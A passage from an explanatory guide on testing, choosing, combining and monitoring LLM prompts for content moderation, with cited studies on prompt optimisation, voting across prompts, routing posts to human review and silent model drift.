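Comparing more prompts makes it more likely that some difference will look significant by chance. Five prompts make ten pairs, and it wouldn't be surprising if one pair had a p-value below 5% even though all five prompts were equally good.

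Reviewers who don't know which prompt gave which verdict should recheck the labels on the 100 disputed posts. Rechecking only these posts is enough for a fair comparison, because correcting a label on any other post changes both prompts' scores equally.

The team should also separate misses from wrongful removals. In this example, the disputed posts might break down as follows, with a miss weighted 5 and a wrongful removal weighted 1.

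| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts that only this prompt flags | 5 | 50 |
| Violations that only this prompt misses | 35 | 10 |
| Cost of these errors | 180 | 100 |

B is less accurate than A but has a lower weighted error total, because it catches 25 more violations. If a wrongful removal counted as 5 and a miss as 1, A would be much better, with a total of 60 against B's 260.

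### Choosing on fresh posts

The prompt with the best score usually got it partly by chance, so its score will tend to fall on new posts. Fang and colleagues recommend three separate steps, which they call Explore, Select and Evaluate. A moderation team can write and revise its prompts on one set of posts, choose between them on a second, and test the chosen prompt once on a third. If the team revises the prompt after seeing the final score, it needs new posts for the next final test.

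This separation matters even more when software writes the prompts. In automatic prompt optimisation, a second language model revises the prompt based on the classifier's mistakes, and the program repeats this many times, keeping the versions that score well. The program can therefore fit the quirks of a small test set much faster than a person could.

Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, used this method to predict how people of a given race and gender would judge offensive posts. For each group and model, the optimiser had 100 posts to learn from and 100 to check its progress. The optimised prompts usually beat a plain prompt and did about as well as prompts containing a short description of the group's values, which another model had written from 14 labelled posts. Neither method beat the plain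 prompt for Hispanic women, the group that called the largest share of its posts offensive.

Atil and colleagues deliberately fitted each prompt to one group's judgements. A platform does the same unintentionally when it optimises a prompt against labels from a single team of reviewers. Testing on new posts won't reveal the problem if the same reviewers label them, so the final test needs some labels from other people.

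An optimiser can also change the policy a prompt applies. *GAAPO* (2025) shows how several optimisers rewrote a one-line prompt asking whether a message was hate speech. One rewritten prompt told the model to act as a team of experts and look for indicators such as "offensive language, derogatory terms, or discriminatory content". Plenty of offensive language is not hate speech, so this prompt may apply a broader policy than the original. Someone responsible for the policy should read an optimised prompt before it goes into use.

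Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, reduce this risk by leaving the policy text untouched. Their program, LEDGER, learns a separate list of rules from 240 to 480 labelled examples. Exceptions come before violations, and each rule states when it doesn't apply. The moderating model cites the rules it used, so the program can count the errors each rule fixes and the correct verdicts it spoils:

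change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct verdicts spoiled) / all posts

This is the same subtraction as 60 minus 40 in the McNemar example. LEDGER keeps rules that do well, revises those that turn correct verdicts into wrong ones and deletes those the model never uses. On two hate speech collections and a set of consumer contract terms, it raised macro-F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points. It also lowered the false positive rate for protected or otherwise sensitive subgroups by up to 24.1 points.

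The lists also worked with models that weren't used to produce them, so LEDGER wasn't only exploiting one model's quirks. It may still have learned the annotators' habits, since the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples. But a policy expert can read the list and delete a rule that reflects an annotator's quirk, which is much harder with a prompt that an optimiser has entirely rewritten.

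### Voting across prompts

A team can also run several prompts and use the majority verdict. If three prompts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three err on the same posts, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, so voting doesn't help. Prompts given to a single model have more in common than different models do, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even different models share biases when their training data overlap.

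A panel of different models may therefore work better. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes a system for classifying harmful German tweets that uses nine voters in three groups, picked in the hope that their errors would differ.

Taking a majority vote across several paraphrases of a prompt makes verdicts steadier. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) used 20 paraphrases of one prompt to have GPT-4o mini sort questions by the type of answer they call for. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the paraphrase. Two prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while two majority votes of ten prompts each matched about 95% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from overlap, since two random groups of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five on average. Accuracy also rose by about 9% with ten prompts, but Liu warns that voting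 can reinforce an error that most of the prompts share.

In moderation, Atil and colleagues combined four prompts in several ways. One gave each prompt a weight based on its accuracy:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A prompt that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% prompt can outvote two 70% prompts. Voting usually beat the best single prompts, but not for every model and group. Only a small classifier trained on the pattern of the four verdicts beat them consistently. Four yes-or-no verdicts can form only 16 patterns, so the classifier only has to learn which final verdict to give for each. Training it requires labelled posts, and every new post needs four calls to the model.

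If label probabilities are available, the team can average them instead of counting votes. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 for "violates" give a two-to-one vote for that label but an average of 0.38. Averaging reflects how narrow the first two verdicts were and avoids the ties that come from counting a few votes.

### Deciding what people review

A post that gets different verdicts from different prompts may also be worth sending to a human reviewer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators. In the more reliable studies, the models' average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided people. For most models, small prompt changes also altered more verdicts on the divisive texts than on the clear ones.

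In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested this kind of signal on 1,000 social media comments. They had GPT-5.4 Nano judge each comment under five prompts, which separately emphasized harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. They wanted to find the quarter of comments on which human annotators disagreed most.

| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence from one prompt | 0.61 |
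| Agreement among ten runs of one prompt | 0.64 |
| Split of votes among the five prompts | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with the similarity of the written reasons | 0.72 |

The last signal gives extra weight to comments for which the prompts produce similar reasons but different verdicts. With five identical prompts, it lost its advantage over a measure based on the reasons alone, so that advantage depended on the prompts having different emphases.

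Even 0.72 is a modest result, and the vote split alone would be hard to use. The prompts split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so reviewing every such split would have sent about three-quarters of the comments to human reviewers. A more manageable 127 comments had both a split vote and similar reasons. An ordinary platform would probably see fewer splits, because the sample contained many contested comments and prompts that emphasise harm are bound to disagree with prompts that emphasise free speech.

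Reviewing a post that divides people may not save money. In Yadav's example, removing a post with p = 0.5 costs 0.5 on average, the same as a review. Yadav found that different signals suited finding comments that divided people and reducing the cost of errors. The model's own confidence was no better than chance at finding divisive comments (AUC 0.46), while its uncertainty across six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, did much better (0.75). Confidence was more useful for reducing the cost of errors, where the six questions were barely better than choosing comments at random.

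Using the model's confidence to choose posts for review worked partly by accident, because a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to a real probability of only about 0.24, close to the threshold of 0.17. A team with corrected probabilities can instead review the posts where the better automatic action would have the highest expected loss.

The six questions also failed on a second collection, a hate speech corpus, with an AUC of 0.52. Wawer and Chudziak's differently framed prompts did help on the same corpus. A signal for routing posts therefore needs its own test, ideally against real moderators' errors, which neither study measured.

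Whatever signal it uses, the team should also have people review a random sample of the posts on which every prompt agrees. Otherwise nobody will see the errors that all the prompts share, such as missing an insinuation.

Human review won't settle every case. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examined Bluesky posts that one model classified as rude and another as safe. Annotators agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of these cases. When reviewers keep disagreeing about one kind of post, the policy probably needs a clearer rule, and the decision belongs in the case library. For hard cases, Kath and colleagues suggest that the model point out the relevant passage and policy clause and the reviewer decide the verdict.

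### When the provider changes the model

A prompt that passed its test may behave differently months later, even if no one has edited it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to look for such changes. Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages about 421 social issues, and counted the refusals. The researchers used the same version of each page every time.

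In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Neither change was announced beforehand. Overall refusal rates were only 1.2% to 3.9%, so a change confined to one topic would hardly show in the average.

The study measured refusals to repeat a text, so it can't show how often moderation verdicts drift. But it does show that a model's behaviour on one subject can change while its name stays the same. The retraining of Perspective, described earlier, also changed toxicity scores without a change of name.

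A team can watch for this by rerunning its prompt on a fixed set of posts, perhaps every week, and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones. Some will change by chance, as 2.4% of flags did when Yue repeated a prompt. A larger share of changed verdicts, or a cluster of changes on one topic, is a reason to repeat the full test, including the rule-swap test. The set needs new posts from time to time because slang and targets change, but the old posts should stay so that results remain comparable.

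Running a downloadable model avoids silent updates but doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Fang and colleagues warn that settings and the computing environment can also affect the output.

### What to write down

Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", which, like a software version history, records every change to a prompt's structure, format and phrasing, with the reason for it. They also suggest logging the inputs, the parts of the policy included in the prompt and the outputs. A team can use these records to match a shift in verdicts to a particular edit, but not to find out how the model interpreted the policy.

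Documenting every small change to a prompt would be a burden, but even small changes can alter verdicts. Software can save each version automatically, which leaves explaining and testing the changes as most of the work. One practical rule is to require a written explanation whenever an edit changes more verdicts on the fixed test set than rerunning the unedited prompt does.

| When | What to record |
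|---|---|
| For each version of the prompt | The exact text, including examples and answer format; the policy version; the reason for the change and who approved it |
| For each version in use | The model's name and version, the dates, the settings, the threshold and the rule for human review |
| For each test | The posts and labels, every run's verdicts, and the posts whose verdicts changed |
| For each live decision | The post and any context shown to the model, the full answer, the score and any human decision |

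Storing the answers matters because the provider may withdraw the old model, and then nobody can reproduce them. If the old model is still available, the log can help explain a sudden rise in removals. The team runs the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. If removals rise with the new prompt on both models, the edit is the likely cause. If they rise with the new model under both prompts, the likely cause is the provider's update. If they rise only when the new prompt runs on the new model, the team has to revise the prompt for that model and test it again.
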